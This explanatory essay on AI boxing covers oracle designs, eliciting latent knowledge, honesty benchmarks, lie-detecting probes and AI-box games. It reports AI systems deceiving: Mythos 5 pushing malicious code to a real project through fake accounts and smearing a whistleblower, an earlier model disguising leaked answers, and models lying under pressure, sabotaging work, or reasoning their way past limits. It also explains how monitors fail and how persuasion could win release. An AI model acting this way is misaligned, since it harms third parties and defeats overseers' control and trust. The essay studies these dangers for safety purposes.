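When there are several kinds of patient, the designer withdraws her trust in stages. Fudenberg and Liang imagine one subgroup in which 65% need treatment and another in which 52% do. As her doubts grow, she hedges first on the 65% subgroup, where the AI can still usefully pick out up to 30% of the patients. Hedging on the 52% subgroup would let the AI pick out only 4%, so she waits longer to do it. Once her doubts pass one half, she stops using the AI for any patient.

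She may also know roughly how informative an attribute can be. If no more than a third of patients need treatment and her doubts are moderate, the best choice is an attribute that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never rule it out. An aligned AI can then identify some patients who certainly need treatment, while a misaligned one is less able to direct treatment to people who don't need it.

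These results are useful for a gatekeeper, but they assume that any harm stays inside the group. That is a fair assumption for heart surgery but a poor one for a microbe that could spread or a machine that could copy itself, since a trial on 1% of the population might then affect all of it. The model also covers only a single decision, and Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated interactions to later work. A misaligned AI might give excellent advice about the first 1% so that the doctors let it advise on the next 40%.

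### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

The gatekeeper might instead try to remove the AI's reason to mislead her. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a design for this called the counterfactual oracle. As a worst case, they assume that at least one of the AI's possible answers would lead people to let it out. They also assume that the AI acts to maximize its reward, which is a score given by its designers' program.

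Each time someone asks the oracle a question, a random draw determines what happens to the answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally nobody ever reads it, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then stores the answer, waits until the correct answer is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Suppose that each answer has a one in a hundred chance of going unread, and that the oracle's reward depends on its accuracy only when that happens. If people read the answer, the reward is zero whatever they do next. An answer designed to talk them into letting the oracle out therefore gets no reward when it is read, and it scores badly when it is unread because it doesn't answer the question. An accurate answer also gets nothing when read, but it scores well when unread. The oracle therefore does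 best to be accurate every time, including in the 99 answers out of a hundred that people read.

The score has to reward honest estimates, and statisticians have rules that do. One of them penalises the oracle by the square of its error. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An answer of 15 will be off by 5 either way, for a penalty of 25. An answer of 10 gets a penalty of either 0 or 100, which averages 50. The oracle does best by giving the average it expects.

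This differs from checking a proof, because nobody has tested the particular answer the gatekeeper reads. She relies on the oracle's incentives, and therefore on several assumptions. The oracle must be unable to manipulate the automatic scoring system. It must care only about the reward for the present question, not about what happens after it shuts down. And if an answer is erased, the gatekeeper must go without one, and nobody may put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle could foresee this and would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

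A gatekeeper should examine the assumption about reward most closely. She keeps the AI in a box because she doesn't know what it wants. If it wants reward, the design gives it no motive to get out. If training has left it with some other aim that it could pursue better outside, a reward of zero won't deter it, and it may write the persuasive answer anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume no limit on the oracle's intelligence, but they do need to know its goal.

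The design also restricts what she can ask, because the scoring system must be able to find out the right answer even when people never see the oracle's. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and reports the result to the scoring system. A prediction of a price three months from now is easier to score, because the price will become public anyway. A design for a new machine is much harder. To score an unread design, an automatic system would have to build and run the machine, which would let the oracle's work act on the world without anyone having looked at it.

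Some questions have answers that change when people hear them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If people did, investors and customers reacted, and it earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 with no prediction earned 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for public ones, because it had learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the prediction. This is a defect in a profit forecast, but it is what the gatekeeper wants for a question such as how much damage a flood would do if nobody received a warning.

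Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they already consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". It can handle some questions that have no obvious right answer. For example, a funder can ask it which of several research projects to support, fund both its choice and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. But the oracle can also be rewarded for predictions that come true because people believe them, such as a tip that makes a share price rise.

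Splitting a longer answer among several such oracles brings back some of the danger. Suppose people think any message of up to five binary digits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but they need to choose among 1,024. Two oracles could supply five digits each. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, halves that are harmless separately could be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions that people can break into small parts, and checking each answer before asking for the next.

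## Whether present AI systems tell the truth to the people who oversee them

A gatekeeper will have questions whose answers she can't check or score, such as what a new drug will do to patients in ten years. To answer those, she needs an AI that tells the truth, and nobody has a reliable way to train one. Training rewards the answers that people rate as true, which can differ from what the AI has worked out.

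The Alignment Research Center calls this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, meaning getting an AI to report what it knows when its overseers don't know it. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) retells the Center's main example. An AI guards a diamond with traps and sensors that no human understands. People watch through a camera and reward the AI if they can see the diamond at the end. Then a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens. The people see a diamond and reward the AI, even though it may have enough information to know the diamond is gone.

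One remedy is to attach a "reporter" to the AI and train it to answer questions about what the AI has computed. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports the AI's own conclusion, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. If people label 1,000 training videos correctly, both reporters score 1,000, so training doesn't favour the honest one. If the photograph fooled the people on three of the videos, the simulator matches their wrong labels and still scores 1,000, while the translator scores 997, so training favours the simulator.

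The Center considered about a dozen solutions and found none entirely satisfactory. In one, a clever operator stages thefts herself, so she can label them correctly even when the camera still shows a diamond. But a reporter that simulates the operator would also pass this test, and would give wrong answers only on tricks she hadn't thought of. Another solution favours simple reporters, on the theory that translating one fact the AI knows takes less work than simulating a whole person. This fails if the AI's concepts are very unlike ours. For example, if the AI tracked the diamond atom by atom, translating its knowledge might be harder than simulating a person.

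These are worst-case arguments, as the Center admits. How honest today's models are is a separate question, and researchers can partly measure it.

### Honesty apart from accuracy

A model that says something false may be lying or may be mistaken. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separated the two by asking a model what it believes and then checking whether it says otherwise under pressure. The test has more than 1,500 examples with six kinds of pressure, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In one kind, private instructions give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. In another, the model has already said something false and may stand by it.

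Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Suppose a small model knows the answers to 70 questions in 100 and a large one knows 95. If each contradicts its own belief 30 times under pressure, the large model knows more but lies just as often. Most leading models did well on earlier truthfulness tests, which Ren and colleagues think mainly measured accuracy, but still had a substantial tendency to lie when pressed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises a later experiment that used the same design and found "approximately 83% yielding to external pressure". It is unclear from the summary whether this means 83% of models or 83% of answers.

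*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports training that roughly halved how often two open models, QwQ and R1, lied about facts when an assigned persona pressured them to. The researchers asked for each belief and each answer under pressure three times, took the majority response, and dropped questions on which the model had no settled belief. An AI judge classified the replies. Claude reclassified 210 of them and agreed with the judge on 89.5%, so the measured lie rates include some judging error. One variant of the training gave QwQ a low lie rate because the model often failed to answer the question asked. It never finished reasoning in 32% of its attempts under pressure, and about a tenth of its replies answered a question it had made up.

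The larger problem for a gatekeeper is that a test like MASK counts whatever the model says when not under pressure as its belief. If an AI has a reason to tell the same lie with or without pressure, as a misaligned AI does when it claims to be safe, the test records the lie as an honest mistake. Much of the pressure in MASK also comes from instructions, so the test measures how readily a model will lie on someone's behalf. That matters a great deal to the public, but less to a gatekeeper who writes the instructions herself.

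Developers watch models at work to look for lies that nobody asked them to tell. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's broadest test, which runs 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One model plays the user and the surroundings, and another scores the tested model on about 30 traits, including honesty. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that came across answers it wasn't supposed to see. It submitted the leaked value but widened the stated margin of error to make the result look plausible. At the time, the model showed high levels of internal activity that researchers associate with avoiding suspicion. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company did not see the behaviour in the final version.

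A more reassuring result comes from *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), which tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI lab and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did find frontier models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling. The two findings are compatible because the second paper collected case studies, which show that a behaviour can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

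### The maintainer in July 2026

In July 2026 a real person had to decide whether to accept code from an AI that was lying to get it approved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether seven of them could find a protected piece of data on simulated computer networks. It had turned internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

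In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to get into the network by the permitted methods. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that the model then submitted malicious code to a public software project because one of the network's servers sometimes used that project. The project's maintainer, who decides what goes into it, refused the code, and Mythos 5 pressed for approval through accounts with invented identities. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer about the code, and that the model tried to discredit him from a separate account. The maintainer never accepted the code, and the model was still pressing for approval when it used up its allowance of text and the run ended. UK AISI found no resulting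 harm in the real world.

The maintainer acted as a kind of gatekeeper and turned the stranger down. But the maintainer could inspect the code, had a warning from someone else who had looked into it, and lost nothing by refusing. A person guarding a boxed AI hopes to get something from it and may have none of those advantages. The case is therefore stronger evidence for checking than for willpower. Even so, UK AISI thought that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

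Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone. UK AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of pursuing a hard task, which a faulty prompt had made look impossible within the rules in some runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Mythos 5 may have had an excuse, because it had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it took them for characters in a simulation, its lies were closer to moves in a game.

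### True answers and bad conduct

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that excuse in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on. They simulated every tool so that nothing reached the real internet.

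After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5's answers were true, but they were a poor guide to what it did when it went back to work. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn an AI's intentions by asking, because Mythos 5 would have done well on a test made up only of questions. Most of the other models in the experiment had a smaller gap between their answers and their conduct.

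Mythos 5's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. People use coding assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was to complete the task, though they admit that this is hard to establish. Anthropic's hypothesis of "momentum", which Deutscher quotes, could also be right. It holds that the model took its earlier actions and its own notes as signs that somebody had approved what it was doing.

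The model had some general reason for its suspicion, since most such tests are simulated. Overseers can also give false information. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour is. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not try. Mythos and Opus are Anthropic's models, and the others are OpenAI's.

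| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

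The two zeros are not equally comforting. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is also striking, because Anthropic had judged the two "roughly comparable" in its own behavioural tests. (Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher than 8%.)

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. They may be better aligned, or they may be better at noticing that someone is testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer models did so much more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment,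 which seems fair on this evidence. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

### Reading lies from a model's internal activity

Much of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning. In December 2026 the Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this reasoning is becoming a less complete guide to how models think, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. Researchers would therefore like to detect lies from activity inside the network, whatever the model writes.

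The usual tool for detecting deception is a probe, a small program trained to distinguish two kinds of internal activity. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one of the simplest. Researchers record a model's activity as a long list of numbers while it answers, then average the lists for honest answers and for deceptive ones separately. The difference between the two averages gives a direction along which deceptive answers tend to differ from honest ones.

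Suppose the activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, averaging (1, 4) for honest answers and (5, 2) for deceptive ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives (4, −2). To score an answer, the probe multiplies its first number by 4 and its second by −2, then adds the results. The honest average scores −4 and the deceptive average scores 16, so a natural cut-off is the midpoint, 6. A new answer with activity (4, 3) scores 10, which is above the cut-off, so the probe flags it as a lie.

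Another kind of probe adds the follow-up question "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No" for the model, and then reads the model's internal activity as it processes that answer.

Simple probes have detected deception very accurately in models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive in response to a trigger. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which such probes scored above 99% on AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 50%. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes are effective at detecting sabotage and deception the model doesn't verbalize, but it also uses deception that researchers induced. In one of its data sets, four models answer true-or-false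 questions wrongly only if the prompt begins with a trigger such as a male first name. In another, the instructions tell the model to deceive.

Lies of other kinds are harder to collect and label. *Did you lie?* (2026) checked a data set in which Llama 3.3 70B seemed to give wrong answers on purpose to avoid helping with something harmful. A second model disputed the official answer in 34% of the cases marked as lies, compared with 13% of those marked as honest. Some of the answers marked as lies may have been correct answers to questions whose official answers were wrong, so a probe's score on such data is hard to interpret.

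*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that lie detectors fail on role-play and rely on spurious correlations. It tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs, and counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. Even if an actor's lines aren't lies, the gatekeeper doesn't know whether the helpful assistant talking to her is itself a role.

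A good lie detector would help the gatekeeper a lot. Suppose she thinks the AI is as likely to be misaligned as aligned, and either kind will tell her that it is safe. That assurance alone leaves the probability that the AI is safe at about 50%. If her detector flags 99% of lies and 1% of true statements, and it doesn't flag the assurance, the probability rises to 99%. But the detection rate was measured on lies that researchers planted. If the detector catches only half the lies of an AI that deceives for its own reasons, the probability rises to just 66%. If it catches only 1%, the probability stays at 50%.

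She can't easily tell which of these detectors she has. To measure the catch rate, she needs known examples of the lies she is worried about, but successful lies go undetected. On questions that no human can answer, nobody can label the examples, which is the same problem as with the diamond. And if motivated reasoning has led a model to believe that the maintainer is simulated, there may be no sign of lying inside it to find.

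### From these models to a far more intelligent one

The failures of 2026 are a reason not to assume that a more intelligent AI will be honest just because its developers trained it to be. Mythos 5 had been through alignment training and still deceived strangers to finish an exercise. The failures are weaker evidence that a more intelligent AI would scheme to leave its box, since Mythos 5 seems to have had no goal beyond completing the task.

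Clean test records are weaker evidence than they appear. Opus 5.5 attacked nobody in 100 scenarios, but a model that attacks 3% of the time would also pass 100 independent scenarios about once in 20 tries. The result therefore supports an upper limit of about 3%, and only for the same model in situations it can't tell from real work. Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears with longer use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour emerged only once Anthropic's staff were using it internally.

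Attack rates also show no steady trend to extrapolate. They rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, perhaps because more capable models got past obstacles that had stopped weaker ones. Rates then fell in Anthropic's later models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice, partly because of experience with earlier models. It is reasonable to argue this way from one model to a slightly better one, but the argument weakens as the gap between them grows, and the report concedes that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

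A model can become more honest and more dangerous at the same time. As quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model on nearly everything it could measure and also as probably its greatest alignment risk. Invented figures show how this might happen with lies. Suppose one model lies in 4% of its answers and its overseers catch 90% of the lies. They catch lies in 3.6% of answers and miss them in 0.4%. Its more intelligent successor lies in only 1% of answers, but so skilfully that the overseers catch only a fifth of the lies. They now catch lies in 0.2% of answers and miss them in 0.8%, so twice as many lies get past them even though the number they catch has fallen eighteenfold.

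## The AI-box games and what their results can show

Even if a gatekeeper can't tell whether the AI is lying, she can decide to keep the box shut whatever it says. Yudkowsky devised the AI-box game to test whether she could stick to that decision. One person plays the AI and tries to talk another, who plays the gatekeeper, into releasing it. They communicate only by typing. In a July 2002 mailing-list message, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to refute people who couldn't imagine an AI convincing them against their will.

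### The rules

Yudkowsky wrote the rules down only after the second game. For the first two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum of two hours. He says he followed the AI player's rules in both anyway, and that he wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules sooner.

The gatekeeper must talk to the AI player for an agreed minimum time, because ignoring the AI player wouldn't test the gatekeeper's resistance. Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours, since typing is slow. Before the time is up, the AI player can lose only by conceding. The AI player can still win afterwards if the gatekeeper chooses to keep talking.

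The AI player may offer the gatekeeper any reward within the story but no real one, because a real bribe would show only that people take bribes. The only real stake is the "handicap", a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box.

Trickery doesn't count as release, so the AI player can win only by persuasion. A real escape might therefore be easier than winning the game.

The gatekeeper may resist in any way she likes. She can use bad logic, drop out of character or refuse without giving a reason. The rules have to allow this because the game tests the claim that she can always say no.

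Other rules restrict the gatekeeper. The AI player decides how the AI's makers built it, what she sees if she inspects its code, and whether its inventions work. If she demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both players treat the cure as real. If she asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. Without these rules, she could win by demanding things that no human player can supply. She doesn't have to care about any of this, and can take the cure and still refuse to let the AI out.

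She also plays alone, and can't consult friends or refer the question to a committee. Nor may she arrange to destroy the AI's hardware if it argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time is up. That rule stops the game from ending at the first argument, but it also means that the results can't show whether such a threat would help a real gatekeeper. (Players later discussed a variant in which she can end the game at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED".)

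Yudkowsky chose these restrictions because they fit the claim he wants to test, which is about what one person can withstand once she has made up her mind. They also remove most of what would protect a real gatekeeper. The player can't run her own tests, sleep on the decision, ask a colleague or shut the AI down. She has only her resolve, so the game mostly tests willpower and doesn't closely resemble a well-run box.

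The players publicly announce the game and the sum at stake beforehand. Afterwards the loser announces the result, which makes it harder for a player to invent a win. Neither may reveal anything else about the conversation unless both agree.

### The games people have reported

Yudkowsky won the first two games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) he describes three more, which he was tempted to play after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he "didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose".

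Tuxedage, a LessWrong member, took up the game in 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), he reports tightening the rules so that the gatekeeper has to consider what the AI player writes and can't just type "k" or browse other websites. He later gave his record as three wins and three losses. That tally matches his reports only if it includes a game he won as gatekeeper, by persuading the AI player to give up and stay in the box. As the AI, he won two games out of five.

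pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, reported a win as the AI and published the conversation with the gatekeeper's consent. More recently, Datawitch, in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (about 2024), described giving in to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours of typing from separate rooms. Gatekeepers have won less famous games too. The writer of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting, and *AI box log* is an early published conversation in which the AI stayed in its box.

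In the table, a game whose last column says "No report of one" rests on the word of the players.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | AI released? | Outside reader of the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes | No report of one |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes | No report of one |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three others | Offers in the thousands | Yes, then no twice | No report of one |
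| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Leotal | Not stated | No | No report of one |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | No | No report of one |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more on release | Yes | Leotal |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 on release | No | No report of one |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Same as Alexei | No | Alexei |
| After September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | Yes | No report of one |
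| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Yes | Anyone (published) |
| About 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Yes | No report of one |
| Undated | Unnamed | Anonymous | Not stated | No | No report of one |
| Undated | Unnamed | Unnamed | Not stated | No | Anyone (published) |

Gatekeepers released the AI in seven of the fifteen games, but this doesn't reliably show how often the AI player wins, because a gatekeeper who simply refuses for two hours has little to report. SoundLogic had won every game he played as gatekeeper before he played Tuxedage, and none of those games is in the table. One reader who replied to Datawitch suspected that gatekeepers don't report wins they expected, and admitted to having done the same.

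Suppose that people had played 150 games and the AI player had won seven, a success rate below 5%. If players reported all seven of those wins but only eight of the gatekeepers' 143, the table would look the same as it does now. Even after beating SoundLogic, Tuxedage still thought that gatekeepers should win by default.

Rumours can also inflate the number of AI wins. In the comments on pinkgothic's report, a reader mentioned another published attempt, which exploited a technicality and had "apparently won once". An anonymous commenter, seemingly the person who had tried it, replied that it hadn't. Another reader, commenting on Tuxedage's win, half remembered a series of games with people from outside LessWrong in which every gatekeeper except one released the AI. This would be valuable evidence if true, but the reader called the memory "extremely fallible".

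### The game with Alexei

When Tuxedage reported his win over SoundLogic, a reader called Alexei replied that this was "weak sauce" and that it wasn't hard to say no. He offered to play any experienced AI player for money. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013) contains Tuxedage's account of what followed and a statement from Alexei.

Alexei put his chance of losing at 2%, and Tuxedage put it at 90%. Once his own money was at stake, Alexei thought harder about how he might lose, and he saw a problem with the rule that lets the AI player control the facts of the story. If the AI player said that the developers had taken extraordinary care over safety, Alexei might feel bound to release the AI. He also worried that the AI player could declare an argument irresistible.

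Tuxedage and Alexei considered a story in which the gatekeeper finds the AI on a computer in the desert, but they dropped it because it needed too many extra rules. They agreed instead that Alexei would decide the facts of the scenario. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people died for every day the AI stayed in its box, Alexei could answer that in this world nobody died.

They played for exactly two and a half hours and typed about 13,000 words. Alexei did not release the AI, though he said he had come close a couple of times and would have lost under the original rules. Tuxedage thought his worst mistake was misreading Alexei's personality. He also regretted that Alexei had to leave as soon as the time was up, because Tuxedage had more prepared.

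The rule change may have mattered more than either player's skill. The usual rules give the AI player too much control over the evidence. The player can make it true within the story that careful people built the AI, while a real AI can only assert it. Alexei's rules gave the gatekeeper too much control, because a real gatekeeper can't stop 150,000 deaths by saying that they don't happen.

Alexei concluded that his failure to think of a persuasive argument had been a terrible way to estimate his chance of being persuaded. This seems right whatever one thinks of the game, because a gatekeeper can consider only the arguments she can invent, and the other player may invent different ones. Yudkowsky likewise argues in his essay that failing to think of such an argument means only that you haven't found one yet.

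However, Alexei's win doesn't show that his 2% estimate was wrong, because a person with a 2% chance of losing will nearly always win. An observer who had thought beforehand that his true chance of losing was equally likely to be 2% or 50% should have concluded from the win that 2% was about twice as likely as 50% (0.98 divided by 0.5). Alexei raised his estimate because of how close he felt he had come to losing, which nobody else can measure.

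### What the players expected

Tuxedage and pinkgothic asked their gatekeepers, before and after playing, to estimate the chance that a real oracle would beat them in a similar game. The last two columns of the table give these estimates.

| Gatekeeper | Expected chance of losing this game | Result | Chance of losing to a real oracle, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | 1%, raised to 10% on hearing about earlier games | Lost | 30% | 99–100% |
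| Alexei | 2% | Won | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Anonymous | Under 1% | Won | 50% | Over 80% |
| Tarwedge | 0% | Lost | 25% | 90% |

All four became more pessimistic about facing a real AI, including the two who had just won. The anonymous gatekeeper had agreed to play in order to prove that winning was trivial. After five hours and 17,000 words, he thought there had been a significant chance that he would give in.

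Some of this may be politeness or pride. Two of the four had agreed to pay $300 to play, and Tuxedage wondered whether he had impressed them only through "post-purchase rationalization", the habit of deciding that whatever you paid for was worth it. Afterwards all four estimated that their opponent would beat an average person between 75% and 90% of the time. Tuxedage won two of his five games as the AI. An average person might be easier to persuade than these volunteers, but neither player had tested that.

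The AI players were no better at prediction. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei, before the rule change, and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous gatekeeper. He lost both games, which would happen only 1.5% of the time if both estimates were right. pinkgothic expected to lose and won. Neither side has been able to predict how these conversations will go, so a gatekeeper should be wary of her own confidence.

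The questions also covered when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. After losing, SoundLogic raised his estimate of the chance of AGI this century from 40% to 60%, and Tarwedge went from 30% to 50%. SoundLogic explained that he had learned more about how people, and Yudkowsky in particular, think. The two winners didn't change their estimates. With only four people, the pattern may mean nothing, but we would also see it if being persuaded on one question made people easier to persuade on another.

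When a reader later asked SoundLogic whether he still stood by his decision to release the AI, he said that after "a fair bit of thought" he didn't, and he suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "let the AI out of the box phase" in him. A gatekeeper who releases a dangerous AI may not be able to undo the decision, as a persuaded juror or customer often can, so the AI needs her agreement only for as long as it takes to open the box.

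### The dispute over secrecy

Yudkowsky defended keeping the transcripts secret in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002). He wrote that people who read them would say they wouldn't have been convinced, and would go on believing they were safe. A reader of Tuxedage's report argued more precisely that a skilled player chooses a different approach for each opponent, so someone who could resist the approach that worked on SoundLogic might still lose to Tuxedage.

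Players also have personal reasons for secrecy. Ra said that the conversation with Datawitch would have gone differently if they had expected others to read it. Another reader added that publication would give the gatekeeper a large extra incentive to hold out, to avoid being known as the sucker who let the AI out.

Outsiders can't distinguish a genuine release from an agreement to report one. *About the AI box experiment* argues that the game shows only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. *AI in a box* notes that Yudkowsky looked for opponents among people who were at least sympathetic to his ideas, and suggests that such a person might agree to report a release because they want the public to see that even a guarded AI is dangerous.

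Yudkowsky says that he bribed nobody and used no special trick, and his rules forbid the AI player from appealing to real-world considerations. A gatekeeper could still let the AI out for the publicity without being prompted, and a transcript wouldn't necessarily reveal that motive. But Yudkowsky also lost two games painfully and wrote about them, and he probably wouldn't have arranged those losses if he were arranging his results.

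Tuxedage refused to publish his logs at any price, but he let two people read one log each. Leotal, his first opponent, confirmed that the game with SoundLogic had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the longer game with the anonymous gatekeeper. Their reports are some evidence, but both readers were fellow players, and Tuxedage himself called Leotal only a "sorta independent" authority.

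One of Datawitch's readers proposed a more careful version, in which a trusted outsider would read the log and publicly answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe and whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out to draw attention to AI safety. That would answer much of the objection without exposing anyone's private conversation. Yudkowsky's rules page records an older suggestion from a reader, Hal Finney, that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public before the game so that everyone can see how firm she is.

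pinkgothic's published log gave Yudkowsky's prediction a small test. One reader responded much as he had expected, writing that someone worried about the AI's intentions would never do what the gatekeeper did. Yet the same reader found the log very convincing about what would happen with a real boxed AI, because somebody would let it out. Another reader went from thinking it unlikely that a sane person would release an AI to thinking it very likely. A third still couldn't believe the result but accepted that it was real. Yudkowsky was right about the reaction, then, but publication also persuaded people in a way that secret wins had not.

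Readers could also check the log for flaws. pinkgothic's outside reviewer, Alexandra Surdina, found nothing that disqualified the win, but she was uneasy about the story the players had agreed on beforehand. In it, competent people had built the AI and trusted the gatekeeper's judgement completely, which might have made him more willing to trust the AI. This is close to the difficulty Alexei had noticed in the rules, and nobody can check the secret games for it.

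### How far the results reach

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but one genuine case is enough to refute the claim that no human could persuade a determined gatekeeper to let the AI out. For that purpose, it doesn't matter that there were few games or that the players chose themselves, though it would matter if the games were faked or half-hearted. The best available case is pinkgothic's win because anyone can read the log, although the players lost part of it in a computer restart and had to reconstruct that part from memory.

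The games can't provide a reliable estimate of how often a gatekeeper would give in, because the players weren't a fair sample. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine losing, though he relaxed it for the higher-stakes games. Tuxedage chose the challengers who bid the most. Most of the known players came from one online community with unusual views about AI. Alexei, for instance, already thought a real oracle would beat him 99% of the time. One reader wondered whether people on LessWrong release the AI because they are too willing to take arguments seriously, a fault the general population "thankfully is less prone to".

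Nothing terrible could happen if a gatekeeper lost, either. As one of Datawitch's critics pointed out, Datawitch knew that releasing Ra would not let a dangerous AI into the world. Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums but only one of three for larger sums, which fits the idea that people hold out better when losing costs them something. But he played only five games, and if money made no difference and his three wins fell at random among them, they would include both small-sum games 30% of the time.

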